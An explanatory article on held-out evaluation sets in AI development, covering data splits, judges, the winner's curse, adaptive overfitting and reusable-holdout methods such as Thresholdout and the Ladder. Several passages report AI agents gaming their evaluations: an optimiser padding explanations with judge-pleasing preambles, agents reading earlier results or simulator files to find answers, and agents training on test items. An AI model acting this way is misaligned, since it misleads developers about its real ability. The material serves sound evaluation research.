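# Held-out evaluation sets in AI development

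## Training data, test data and judges

A held-out evaluation set is a group of test cases that developers keep out of an AI system's training so that they can measure how it handles work it has not seen before. The practice is much older than language models. Public tests built on it, called benchmarks, date from pattern-recognition research in the late 1950s, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

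Developers test a system on cases it did not learn from, because a high score on its training cases could mean that it memorized them rather than learned the skill. A program that stored every training contract with its correct answer would score 100% on those contracts and be useless on new ones. Real systems seldom go that far, but they do pick up patterns that appear in a small sample by chance.

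*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on AI agents for contract and code review, describes a language model meant to rate software quality as senior engineers would. Wahi revised the model's instructions until its ratings exactly matched the engineers' on 80% of 15 code directories. With the same instructions, the model matched the reference ratings on only 51.9% of the full collection of 54 directories, which included those 15. This implies about 41% agreement on the other 39. Some of the drop may have occurred because a second model, not the engineers, supplied the reference ratings for those 39.

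### Dividing 300 cases

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to review incoming contracts. The agent is a language model inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Developers can improve either part, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) explains. The team responsible for the agent has 300 past contracts, and for each one a lawyer has recorded which clause, if any, breaks company policy, and why.

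The team uses 120 of these contracts as training data. The agent learns from them directly, because the team either adjusts the model's weights on them or pastes some into the prompt as worked examples. Another 80 form the development set, also called a validation set. The team does not train on these, but engineers run the agent on them and read its mistakes to decide what to change. The last 100 are a sealed set. Neither the engineers nor any program that helps them revise the agent receives these contracts, the lawyers' answers or a list of which ones the agent got wrong. A colleague outside the team runs the test and reports one figure.

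"Held-out" is the looser term. It means only that the cases were not used in training, so it covers all 180 remaining contracts. Readers can't tell from a "held-out score" alone whether the developers used it to guide their work.

Researchers make similar divisions under other names. In *SEAR* (2026), a robotics project in which language-model agents develop control programs for robots, each randomised task has three groups of starting positions. The agents use the first group freely. A separate judge grades their programs on the second group during development and reports the results back, then grades them on the third group once, at the end. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has launched a programme in which developers volunteer their models and the institute runs them on blind data in a closed-off environment.

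Statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers have historically published theirs online. Hardt finds that this worked better than the theory would suggest. Rankings of image-recognition models carried over well from one dataset to another, though the accuracy figures did not.

### Judges and what they receive

A judge is whatever scores an output. For a coding agent, it is often a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. For a question with one right answer, an answer key and a matching rule are enough. Other outputs need a person, or a language model with written criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls all of these graders and divides them into code-based, model-based and human graders. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they mark valid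 answers wrong when they come in an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle free text, but their scores vary from run to run and need checking against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

Contract review shows both weaknesses. One code-based judge in Wahi's system compared the passage the agent quoted with the passage the human reviewer had marked. It divided the number of words the two passages shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them, and required a score of at least 0.5. If a reviewer marks 60 words and the agent quotes only the 25 that matter, the score is 25/60, or 0.42, and a correct answer fails. A model-based judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the agent had flagged a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, which seriously breached the governing policy.

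The judge context is everything the judge receives when it scores: the case, the reference answer, the scoring rubric, its instructions and sometimes its earlier verdicts. A judge that receives too little can pass a false claim. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent can end its conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The context also usually contains the answers, so any person or system that can read it can see the test cases and their answers.

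### One improvement cycle

The cycle starts with a run, in which the agent reviews the 80 development contracts and the team saves a record of each review. The judge then scores the reviews and passes 60 of them, or 75%. In the next step, diagnosis, an engineer reads the 20 failures and notices that in eight of them the agent overlooked renewal terms in an annex. The engineer adds an instruction to the prompt to search the annexes and runs the 80 contracts again. This time 66 pass. The last step is promotion, the decision to replace the current agent with the changed version.

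An optimiser is whatever changes a system in response to feedback. In this story it is the engineer, but it can also be a training algorithm or another AI agent. In Wahi's system, language models do nearly all of the work. One receives the failed cases and writes a diagnosis, a second drafts a revision of the prompt, and a third grades the draft. Only a coordinating agent can apply the revision. It then re-runs the cases and keeps the revision if the pass rate has not fallen. Otherwise, the models get a limited number of attempts at a repair before the coordinator restores the old prompt.

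Wahi's largest suite had 100 contracts. The coordinator set 19 aside and used only their overall pass rate after each round. Wahi calls the other 81 training cases, but they served as a development set because they guided edits to a prompt rather than changes to the model's weights. One optimisation pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 and by 10.5 on the 19.

The team in the example has so far promoted new versions based on the same cases it was fixing, but promotion needs separate evidence. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a separate gate, in which a fixed scoring program compares the candidate with the current version on hidden cases. These cases don't overlap with the training cases, the agent's own tests or the final evaluation. Because the gate doesn't use the final evaluation, promotion decisions don't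 optimise for it.

A stricter design keeps held-out results from influencing any decision until the work is over. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), an agent practised 22 simulated robot tasks for 15 rounds, and every decision to accept a revision was based on five development starting positions. The researchers ran each saved version on ten fresh positions per task, or 220 trials per version, only after all the rounds were complete and the versions were frozen. The resulting learning curve showed how well each version performed on positions that had played no part in its development, but it came too late to guide the learning.

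### Four points where test information crosses over

A held-out test item, such as a contract, or a close copy of it may already be in the language model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can also happen later. Testing a model that another company hosts means sending that company every test item. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the host may log those items, which can then end up in future training data.

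Selecting by score is subtler, because nobody has to see a test case. If the team tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score on the sealed set, that set has influenced the agent's design. A University of Cambridge course handout, *Dataset splitting*, describes a hypothetical student whose method climbs from 64% to 77% on the same 100 test items over eight attempts, and asks how a sceptic should interpret the gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the result of such repeated testing adaptive overfitting. Outsiders can rarely check for it because, according to Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it worked to improve on.

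Third, an agent that can open files or search the web during the test may find the answers instead of working them out. Some of Wahi's agents did this when they had access to earlier results. The separate judge in *SEAR* did not entirely prevent it, as agents still found workarounds such as reading the geometry of objects from the simulator's files.

Finally, the judge's output can reveal information about the test cases. A remark such as "Failed: the agent missed the renewal term in annex B" gives away the answer to that case. Such remarks are meant to guide improvements when they concern development cases, and *JET* (2026) describes a judge that can supply structured diagnostics, as well as a score, to the program that proposes the next change. The same remarks on sealed cases would reveal what those cases contain. Even from verdicts without comments, an optimiser learns over enough rounds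 what kinds of output that particular judge favours.

### How far chance moves a pass rate

All of these leaks push scores up, but scores also move without any leak. The 100 sealed contracts are a sample of the contracts the company might receive, and another sample would have given another figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases it is

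$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the agent passes 80 of the 100 sealed contracts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 72% to 88%. The team would need 400 sealed contracts to halve that width.

Suppose the next version passes 84, fixing six earlier failures but failing two contracts that the previous version passed. Miller advises comparing the two versions case by case, since both faced the same contracts and a hard one tends to be hard for both. The standard error of the four-point gain is then about 2.8 points, and the interval runs from roughly −1.5 to +9.5. The gain may be real, but 100 cases are too few to establish that. The colleague who holds the sealed set can calculate this without telling the engineers which eight contracts changed.

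The formula assumes independent cases. If the 100 cases were clauses from only 20 contracts, clauses from the same contract would tend to succeed or fail together, and the true uncertainty would be larger. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. The formula already includes the randomness of a single run, which arises because a model may answer the same question differently twice. Lambert reports that this randomness alone gave re-runs of the same models a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most recent reasoning benchmarks.

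Wahi's parallel gains look less secure given the small sample. A rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net change of two contracts. Wahi argues that the two groups are unlikely to have moved so similarly by coincidence, and notes that re-running an unchanged suite seldom shifted the result by more than one case. But the standard error on 19 cases is 7 to 11 points for any pass rate between 50% and 90%, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

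### Two ways for a good score to mislead

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI development, it covers two failures with different remedies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes between error caused by learning on a finite sample and error caused by an objective that differs from what the developer wants.

In the contract example, let *D* be the agent's pass rate on the development cases, and *S* the rate it would reach on all contracts of this kind with the same judge. Let *G* be the share of contracts it reviews as the company really wants. Then

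$$D - G = (D - S) + (S - G)$$

The first bracket is the error from fitting these particular cases. A sealed set reveals it because the sealed pass rate estimates *S*. If the agent passes 90% of the development contracts and 75% of the sealed ones, the 15-point gap estimates how much of the development pass rate comes from fitting the 80 contracts its engineers studied. The second bracket is the error from fitting a measure that differs from the goal. If the same judge scores the sealed set, the sealed pass rate contains that error too, and adding sealed contracts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

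Wahi saw the second failure in a judge that compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock preamble full of words the judge scored highly. The explanation score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. Such a preamble works on any contract, so it would probably have raised the score on a sealed set too.

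Faulty reference answers can do the same damage as a faulty judge. In another of Wahi's suites, the software that loaded the reviewers' decisions recorded some violations as compliant, including an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent rightly flagged the omission, the judge marked the agent wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A sealed set drawn from the same loaded data would have contained the same kind of error, so the deletion could have raised the agent's score on it. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to score the agent against the contracts or the reviewers' original comments instead of the stored labels.

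## How choosing by score inflates the score

A team can overfit a test set without anyone seeing a single item, simply by keeping whatever scores best on it. Suppose the team builds 100 versions of an agent, and each version would get exactly 70% of all possible cases right. The team runs all of them on the same 1,000 held-out items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or 1.45 percentage points, so most scores fall between 67% and 73%. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The team can therefore expect its best version to score

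$$70\% + 2.51 \times 1.45\% \approx 73.6\%$$

On another 1,000 items, that version would score about 70%, like the other versions. The extra 3.6 points come from luck with these particular items, and the team selected for that luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ten versions would give an expected best score of 72.2%, and a thousand, 74.7%. The inflation grows much faster as the test shrinks. If the contract-review team tried twenty versions on its 100 sealed contracts, and every version was truly 80% accurate, the best would score about 87%.

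### Candidates that resemble one another

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent, which is seldom true in practice. Twenty prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same hard contracts, so an unlucky draw of hard contracts lowers all twenty scores together without favoring any of them. Only the error specific to a candidate can make it the winner. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example with 100 versions, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected best score from 73.6% to 72.6%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 71.1%.

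Real differences in quality matter too, because a winner may partly deserve its lead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers both effects. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, *e* the standard deviation of each candidate's own error, and κ the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (2.51 for *K* = 100). On fresh items, the best-scoring candidate's gain over the current system is overstated on average by

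$$\kappa \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With *s* = 0 and *e* = 1.45, this gives the 3.6 points above. If the true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the winner would score 5.1 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy.

Hu and Tang tested a model of score inflation on loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the language model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. Between 44% and 60% of the error variance was specific to individual candidates rather than shared among them. For candidates of equal quality, that would cut the inflation to between two-thirds and three-quarters of what it would be if their errors were independent.

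In the pre-registered part of the study, the model saw examples of its failures only from a separate pool, so the selection items could influence the loop only through scores. After 20 rounds with 16 selection items, the final instruction still scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 held-out items, depending on the task and model. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the task was to classify bank customers' questions, loops with 16 items raised the score on those items by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy did not change by more than the margin of error.

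### Three sources of false promotion

A promotion is false if the new version is no better than the one it replaces. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources: selection within a round, repeated testing and adaptive dependence.

The best-of-100 calculation describes selection within a single round, but repeated testing can lead a team to adopt harmful changes even when each round has only one candidate. Suppose every proposed change lowers accuracy by one standard error of the comparison. Each change will still look like an improvement 16% of the time by chance. Over ten rounds, a team that adopts any change with a higher score has an 82% chance of adopting at least one harmful change.

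Both problems would arise even if the team drew new contracts for every round, and statisticians have standard corrections for them. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. A team that wants at most a 5% risk over 200 comparisons requires each one to pass at the 0.025% level, so the 200 risks add up to no more than 5%.

That sum is valid only if nobody used the test items in designing the candidates. Adaptive dependence breaks this condition. Suppose an engineer notices that longer prompts have done well on the sealed contracts and makes the next prompt even longer. Longer prompts may suit contracts in general, or they may happen to suit these 100. In the second case, the new prompt benefits from the same coincidence, and its risk of passing by a fluke is no longer 0.025%. Counting the tests the team ran does not fix this, because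 different results would have led the engineer to different candidates. A valid correction has to allow for all the candidates that might have arisen. REUSE, the promotion method that Sun and colleagues propose, is based on this principle.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

The gap between fixed and adaptive candidates has a precise form. For *k* candidates chosen without reference to *n* test items, the probability that any measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

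$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*). On 4,000 items, 401 fixed candidates all score within 3.5 points of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence. A million fixed candidates would widen the margin only to 4.7 points. The error is of order √(log *k* / *n*), so a test set can accurately score a very large number of candidates if their designers never learn from its results.

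Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how quickly this protection fails once they do. Their setting was Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants receive the test items without the correct labels and submit lists of predicted labels. During the competition, a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the test set. The rest determines the final ranking. Blum and Hardt's attack needs no model and never looks at the items. For a task with two possible labels it runs as follows:

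1. Submit *k* lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better, which will be about half of them.
3. For each item, take the label that the majority of the kept lists assign to it.
4. Submit the resulting list.

Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. In a rough calculation for 400 random lists, the 200 or so that survive step 2 are right on about 50.6% of the leaderboard labels, by luck. A majority vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined list is right on about 57% of the leaderboard labels, whereas the best single random list would reach only about 52%. On the other 8,000 labels, the combined list is right half the time, because the attacker has no information about them.

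Only the last of these 401 submissions depended on earlier results, but its score overstates its true accuracy by 7 points, twice the 3.5-point margin that covers 401 fixed submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack's advantage is of order √(*k* / *n*), so quadrupling the number of random lists roughly doubles it. Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 points here, and Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places.

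The attack works against a host that reports plain scores, so a cleverer way of answering might resist it. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that any efficient method has limits. In their setting, an analyst asks what share of a whole population has some yes-or-no property, such as being a contract that a given agent reviews correctly. A program holding *n* sampled cases must answer each question to within a small constant error. The program can answer a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes them in advance, but no efficient program can stay accurate on more than about *n*³ questions if the analyst chooses each one based on earlier answers. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

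The proof constructs an analyst who recovers the hidden sample one case at a time. If the program answers accurately, about *n*² carefully designed questions reveal one sampled case. The analyst then excludes that case from later questions and repeats the procedure. Once only a few cases remain unknown, the program is in effect working from a tiny sample, and the analyst can easily find a question that it answers badly.

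Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*² questions for a test set of *n* items, or about a million questions for 1,000 items. This matches the best known efficient method. The limit applies when every answer must be accurate, and developers often need less. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) points out that finding the best of a series of models is an easier problem with much better guarantees.

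### How heavily reused test sets held up

These results are for the worst case. By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade, so it was possible to check the effect of reuse in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

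Every model did worse on the new test sets, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. The pattern across models suggests a cause other than adaptive overfitting, even though the drops were large enough to look like a severe case of it. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning, but they lost the least. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best recent model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one.

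Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original ImageNet scores. But the argument is indirect. A harder test can widen the differences between models, which could hide a small amount of adaptive overfitting.

Kaggle's archive allows a cleaner comparison, because the site randomly splits each test set into a public part, which entrants get scores on, and a private part, which they don't. Neither part should be harder than the other, so a public score higher than the private one is a direct sign of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and focused on the 34 scored by plain accuracy.

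In 33 of those 34 competitions, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. In the exception, the split between public and private test items was not truly random. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores typically differed by no more than about a percentage point. One speech-recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items, and its top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

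Some overfitting did occur. In most of the competitions they examined in detail, Roelofs and colleagues found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions. Two other competitions had substantial gaps among the top submissions. One had only 90 public test items. The other had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from only seven people, so there were far fewer independent cases than recordings.

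### Whether the reassurance extends to AI agents

Several explanations for these mild results fit the mathematics above. Most of the test sets were large, which limits how much luck can raise the winning score. Leading entries also tended to make similar errors, which leaves less room for one to win by luck. In a photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, for example, the top 50 submissions failed on roughly the same items. Models could also still be improved, so a high score usually reflected a better model.

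Another explanation is how people used the scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that an entrant who only checks whether a new submission clearly beats the previous best learns little about the hidden labels, and is in effect following the Ladder, their method for protecting a leaderboard. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that successful strategies are simple enough to fit in a very short description, which can hold little information about the quirks of the test set.

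An AI agent that tries hundreds of variants may or may not meet these conditions, but in an experiment by Sun and colleagues it largely did. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest cover. The loop used a fixed set of 2,000 items to decide which changes to keep. When it promoted the best-scoring change, about 19% of promotions were false. Yet the final system had truly improved by 7.0 points, and its score on the reused set overstated this by only 0.4. A Bonferroni correction eliminated false promotions in all 30 runs, even though it makes no allowance for adaptive dependence, so selection within rounds and repeated testing can account for the false promotions in this experiment. With the correction, however, the loop promoted so few changes that the true improvement was only 2.4 points.

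Hu and Tang's loops tried far fewer variants, at most 80 per run, but overstated their results far more. Their smallest selection sets had 16 items instead of 2,000. Their loops also found few useful changes. After the first rewrite of a basic instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current one, and the average rewrite made the instruction worse. When few candidates are better, the one with the highest score is more likely to have been lucky. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over its round's average was real.

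GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts, showed the same inflation. When Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation items on a task of classifying questions by topic, its validation score rose by 38.8 points, while accuracy on held-out items rose by 19.2. On the bank customers' questions, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. None of these experiments covered loops that rewrite an agent's whole harness.

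The optimiser's intent also matters. Bertran and colleagues gave AI research agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score whatever the consequences. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Because the agents could see the validation items, the experiment tested more than choosing by score. Still, it shows that a team can't assume an agent will have the restraint that may have protected the older benchmarks.

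### Correcting the winner's score

Statisticians can correct a winner's score after it has been selected. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a general method that gives valid confidence intervals for the best of several candidates, however their errors are related. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a procedure for language models that developers have tuned against a benchmark.

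SIREN starts after tuning has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts or programs and takes a pool of items that the tuning did not use. SIREN randomly splits this pool in half, uses scores on one half to weight the candidates, and then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other half. Within a split, no item helps both to choose a candidate and to grade it. SIREN repeats this over ten random splits and averages the results. A resampling step then gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about which candidate to choose.

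Xu and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven openly available models. The usual method, reporting the top candidate's score, overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. It also correctly identified whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of 176 comparisons, compared with 109 for the usual method.

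The comparison favors SIREN because the reference value was the expected score under SIREN's own weighting. With the settings in these experiments, a candidate that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist. A developer who deploys the top candidate may get higher actual accuracy than that average. One of the alternatives Xu and colleagues tested also used repeated splits but always picked the top scorer. Its figures were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the usual ones, and that gap is probably a better estimate of the winner's curse in this experiment.

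SIREN's guarantee also requires that the shortlist stay frozen and that the items not be used for tuning. SIREN corrects for choosing among finished candidates, so the guarantee doesn't hold if developers used the same items to design those candidates.

Hu and Tang tested a check that needs fewer evaluations, for loops that are still running. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop had used with 16 selection items. The check removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred unused items. Requiring the loop to confirm each winner on a second half of the selection set before promoting it did not produce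 better final instructions than promoting anything with a higher score.

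## Reusing a test set by revealing less of its results

A team that has to keep using one test set can limit what the optimiser learns from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that limiting the total information the optimiser could have learned from the test set is enough to limit overfitting to it.

Suppose the test set can influence the final system only through one of *M* possible messages. Once the training data and any random choices are fixed, each message leads to one particular system, so at most *M* systems can result. In principle the team could list them all before drawing the test set. The earlier bound for fixed candidates then covers the whole list at once, including the system that the actual message picks out. With probability at least 1 − δ, that system's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy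 by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of test items, δ is the permitted probability of failure, ln is the natural logarithm, and ε is a fraction, so 0.05 means 5 percentage points.

With 1,000 items and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 points if the optimiser learns nothing from the test set (*M* = 1). Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 messages and widen the margin to 7.3 points. Ten exact scores, each with 1,001 possible values, allow about 10³⁰ messages and widen it to 19 points. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually much smaller, as the Kaggle competitions showed.

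### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed two programs that stand between an analyst and a held-out set. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can query the held-out set only through the program. With the program called Thresholdout, the analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the program proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
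2. It checks whether the two averages are close, with a little random noise in the comparison.
3. If they are close, it confirms this and reveals nothing more.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted the training set, and the program returns the held-out average with random noise added.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single held-out case would barely change the probability of any answer. An analyst therefore learns very little about individual cases. This protection weakens with each noisy answer, but it still holds when the analyst bases new questions on earlier answers.

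Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the analyst overfits at most about *n*² times. This is consistent with the limit of about *n*² adaptively chosen questions, because confirming a result uses almost none of the budget. The University of Pennsylvania pointed out in *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015) that the algorithm could also warn users when they were exhausting a dataset. The method is poorly suited to models that memorize their training data, because nearly every check will find a gap between training and test results and use up part of the budget.

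Their other program, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out set, such as whether a model's accuracy is at least 80%. It relies on the counting argument instead of noise. If an analyst asks 1,000 questions and at most five answers are "no", a list of the positions of the "no" answers describes the whole exchange. There are about 8 trillion such lists, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers when the number of "no" answers is unlimited. With 10,000 test items, this limit reduces the margin of error from 19 points to 4. The Ladder and REUSE also depend on informative answers being rare.

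### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the organiser never sees the entrants' training scores. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point. For each submission, the Ladder measures the error rate on the leaderboard items. If this is more than η below the best published rate, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it republishes the old best. An entrant who cuts the error rate from 20% to 19.6% learns only that the change was not a clear improvement.

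Error rates can't fall below zero, so the Ladder can publish only about 1/η improvements. We can describe a whole competition of *k* submissions by listing when each improvement came and what rate the Ladder published, so ln *M* is roughly (1/η) ln(4*k*/η). If we ignore the slowly growing logarithm of 1/η, the counting bound gives an error of order √(ln *k* / (η*n*)). Withholding smaller improvements adds an error of up to η. A smaller η reduces this second error but allows more published improvements, and therefore more possible messages, which increases the first. The two errors balance when η is about (ln *k* / *n*)^(1/3), so the total error is also of that order.

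When the test set returns plain scores, the attack with random labels inflates its score by an amount that grows with √*k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. The Ladder can do better because it guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far.

The guarantee is still weak for tests of ordinary size. With 401 submissions and 4,000 items, even the best choice of η leaves a margin of about 21 points, three times what the attack gained against plain scores. In experiments the Ladder did much better. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its step automatically, requiring a submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the item-by-item difference. They call this rule a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated testing. They also adapted the attack to combine only the random lists that had set a new record. The bias was no larger than expected from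 the best of *k* random lists, because each record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker has few lists to combine.

The Ladder would have done little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt used it to re-run a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions and 3,600 leaderboard items, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

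### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues went further and withheld the score altogether. In their version of the Ladder, an AI research agent submits a model and learns only whether it beat the best so far. The information that has reached the agent by the *j*-th improvement is the list of submissions that improved. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so with at most *T* submissions the number of possible lists is

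$$\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

Bertran and colleagues fixed the limits in advance at 50 submissions and seven improvements. At the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible lists. With 5,000 test items and the 5% risk split evenly over the seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The limits must be chosen before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the count would leave out lists that could have occurred.

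They tested this on eight machine-learning tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, two image-classification tasks, generating images, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and language modelling. An agent running on Claude Opus repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and submitted it. For each task, three runs received numerical scores and three received only one bit of feedback per submission. On all eight tasks, the one-bit runs did as well as the scored runs, or slightly better, on items the agents had never used.

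On the five classification tasks, a formula that accounts for accuracies near 100% varying less from sample to sample narrowed the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Accuracy on the reused items differed from accuracy on the separate ones by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margins. Some later models had intervals entirely above those of earlier ones, which established real progress without fresh data.

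The agents that received full scores did not visibly overfit either, probably in part because the test sets were large, with 5,000 to 50,000 items on the classification tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents lose little performance with one-bit feedback on tasks like these, but it could not show how much overfitting such feedback prevents. Bertran and colleagues suggest that coarse feedback was enough because the agents were choosing between quite different strategies with large effects. Fine adjustments to an already good system may need more detailed feedback.

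### Short prompts for a fresh agent

Their other experiment limited how much information the search could pass on. An agent first searched using numerical scores. A second agent then compressed the first agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A fresh agent had to train a model using only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. Information about the test items could therefore reach the new model only through the prompt.

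Bertran and colleagues repeated this at 41 points where a search had found a new best model. With 32 tokens, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41. The three failures were all on image classification, and doubling the prompt length did not reduce their number. On six of the tasks they also tried an empty prompt. Fresh agents then did only about as well as the first attempt in the original search, so the prompts did carry information. For one language model with about 30 unusual design choices, 16 tokens were enough to preserve the performance, but eight were not.

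The formal guarantee for these prompts is loose. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the test set has 5,000 items, the margin for a 32-token message is about 20 points. The guarantee also applies only to the copy, not to the original model. A successful copy is evidence that the original strategy was simple, but it does not guarantee the original's accuracy.

The idea depends on overfitted results being hard to copy. Bertran and colleagues tested this with runs they had deliberately overfitted by letting agents see the test items. On some tasks they also shrank the test set, to as few as 200 images, or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the test items. Fresh agents then tried to copy the results from prompts of up to 128 tokens. The copy fell more than 5% short of the original result at all 38 points where the original agent had badly overfitted, and at only six of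 the other 64.

These cases were blatant and easy to detect, since hundreds of memorized answers can't fit into 128 tokens. Milder overfitting may be harder to detect this way. A single setting that happened to suit the test items takes only a few tokens to write down, so a fresh agent could copy it along with the rest of the strategy and get the same lucky gain.

### PACE: betting on a candidate

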